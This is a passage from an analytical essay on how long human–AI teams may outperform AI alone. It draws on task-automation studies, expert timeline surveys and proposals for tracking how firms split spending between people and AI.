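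The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose that, for each of ten tasks in a job, AI has a 90% chance of overtaking every team by 2035. If these chances are independent, AI has about a 35% chance of overtaking teams at all ten by then. For a 50% chance of overtaking teams at all ten, the chance for each task would have to be about 93%.

The simple version is exaggerated, because a surplus at one step can often make up for a shortage at another. For example, an office with unlimited capacity for reading claims could work out which houses don't need a visit. Economists disagree about how much such substitution matters. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews some estimates in which sectors with little AI limit the gains elsewhere, and others in which growth accelerates enormously because AI takes over research as well as production.

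Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think the weak links are open-ended tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on tasks with an easily verified answer. Their main evidence is a test in which AI agents had to carry out open-ended AI research and write it up. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a survey, taken before the experiments began, in which twelve of its coauthors disagreed about the likely result. Five gave the agent a 20–30% chance of reaching the highest standard, four gave it 40–60%, and one gave it 95%. Seven expected that if the agent failed, the cause would be a lack of creativity and judgement.

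Data from inside OpenAI also fit the idea of a chasm. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success in the company's own research. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than trends from METR's benchmark had implied. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work because they need tasks a computer can mark.

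However, the test of open-ended research consisted of two case studies, and its designers described what agents could do as of June 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that a paper from an earlier automated system did pass peer review, at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. It also tentatively extrapolates that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. If that is right, the chasm will close, at least in AI research, less than two years after Kapoor and colleagues described it.

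Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects. In their example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They don't regard this delay as fixed, and ask whether testing can be made faster. This is mostly an argument about adoption. A hospital's wait for trial evidence before it can use a drug doesn't show that a human chemist still improves on the AI that designed the drug.

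In a July 2026 keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that the view holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

### What if every link improves at once?

One language model can read an insurance claim, price it and answer the customer's letter. If a general-purpose system improves at all the steps of a job together, it may take over the last step soon after the first.

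*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI suddenly masters narrow sets of tasks, in "crashing waves", or improves steadily across many tasks, in a "rising tide". Experienced workers made over 60,000 assessments of AI's attempts at more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. The study found little sign of crashing waves and mostly found a rising tide. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030.

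These rates are for work of "minimally sufficient" quality, a much lower standard than beating a good team. If a job needs ten such tasks in a row and failures are independent, an 88% success rate per task gives only a 28% chance of completing the whole job, and a 97% rate gives 74%. A person who catches failures between steps would still be valuable at either rate.

A tide that lifts every task equally also leaves the hard ones behind the easy ones. How long they stay behind depends on the speed. Let w be the number of times AI's error rate halves while a team is best at a single task, d the number of halvings by which the hardest task lags behind the easiest, and h the time each halving takes. If the job's cyborg period runs from the first task at which a team leads to the last, its length is

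(w + d) × h

In the first illustration, w was about 3.3 halvings. If the hardest task lags by two halvings, the job's cyborg period lasts 5.3 years when errors halve every year, and 21 months when they halve every four months. Faster general progress shortens both parts of the period. This weakens the case for long periods but doesn't refute it, because a lagging task can still lengthen the period by more than half.

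The study by Mertens and colleagues covers only tasks that a language model could attempt, which excludes visiting the damaged house. For jobs with a physical or face-to-face step, the lag d depends on progress in robotics or on whether customers will accept a machine, and progress with text is weak evidence about either.

### What expert surveys imply

AI researchers seem to expect decades to pass between AI being able to do every task and AI being able to do every occupation. The newest large survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace,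 Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the earlier figures.

| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both questions in the 2023 survey asked when "unaided machines" could do the work better and more cheaply than human workers, and both told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The gap between the answers therefore can't be read as a forecast that people will keep working beside AI for half a century. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation at about the same time as they can do every task. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* adds that Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, originally meant "task" to be broad enough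 to include a whole occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but think it may be an effect of framing. Each respondent got one of the two questions at random. Before answering, the group asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think of weak links that the other group overlooked. Only the group asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

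Other changes in wording matter almost as much. In 2023, people asked for the year matching a given probability put an even chance of AI doing every task 17 years away, while people asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the task and occupation answers into one estimate, partly because the earlier task dates get far more publicity. This gives a fairer summary of opinion, but the two answers remain inconsistent.

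Neither question mentions human–AI teams, so even perfect answers wouldn't tell us when a cyborg period would end. A forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has the same problem. In spring 2026, its median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, if it comes this century. The definition requires AI to outperform a very good professional on 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, but the weak links would be in the remaining 10%.

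Experts have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from. Only about 10% of those invited replied.

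People at those companies expect much faster change in their own work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. The staff see new models first, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and much of their work is the kind that AI does best.

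Karger and colleagues asked economists to suppose that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists still expected 55% of US adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% now, and attributed only about half of the fall to AI. They may expect firms to adopt AI slowly even after it outperforms people, or expect people to move to new jobs. The economists and other experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so better forecasts of AI's abilities would resolve only part of this disagreement.

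### Following the money

Tracking how each domain divides its spending between people and AI, as Gavenčiak proposed, would come closer to measuring what is happening than asking people what they expect. In his comment under *Cyborg Periods*, he expected the curves to differ between domains but share some common shape, which forecasters could use to calibrate their models.

Existing surveys of AI use are too crude to predict how long a cyborg period will last. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the past three years. The survey counts a firm as a user whether it spends $20 a month on AI or half its budget.

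Someone has to decide which costs to count. For trading firms, Gavenčiak would include the cost of developing AI tools but perhaps leave out basic statistical software. For coding, he would leave out automated testing, which belongs to an earlier wave of automation. In advertising, he might count the salary of a specialist who runs the AI as AI spending, if the firm would not otherwise employ that person. This last choice could greatly change the result, because most accounting rules would treat that salary as human spending.

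Falling prices cause a bigger problem. Suppose a project used to involve $90 of routine work and $10 of difficult work, all done by people. AI takes over the routine part for $30, so it now receives 75% of the spending. Then its price falls to $1 and its share drops to 9%, although people and AI are each doing the same work as before. An analyst who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that AI was doing less. Weak links lower AI's share in the same way across a whole industry, because the steps that still need people come to account for most of the spending.

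Recording the hours of human work per finished project would also help. In the example, these hours stay the same when the price of AI falls, and they would drop only if AI took over some of the difficult part. Analysts could also apply Gavenčiak's test of a tenfold change in price by comparing countries, since programmers earn several times as much in some as in others. If firms in high-wage countries still hire programmers to direct the same AI agents, people are probably hard to do without, but if only firms in low-wage countries do, the cyborg period may be close to its end.

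Spending records would give some warning of the end of a long cyborg period, because human hours per project would fall for years beforehand. In a domain that skips the period, they would give no warning, because nearly all the money would go to people until AI alone became the better choice. Regular tests of AI working alone could reveal the coming switch earlier, since scores would start to rise before anyone had a reason to pay for AI alone.
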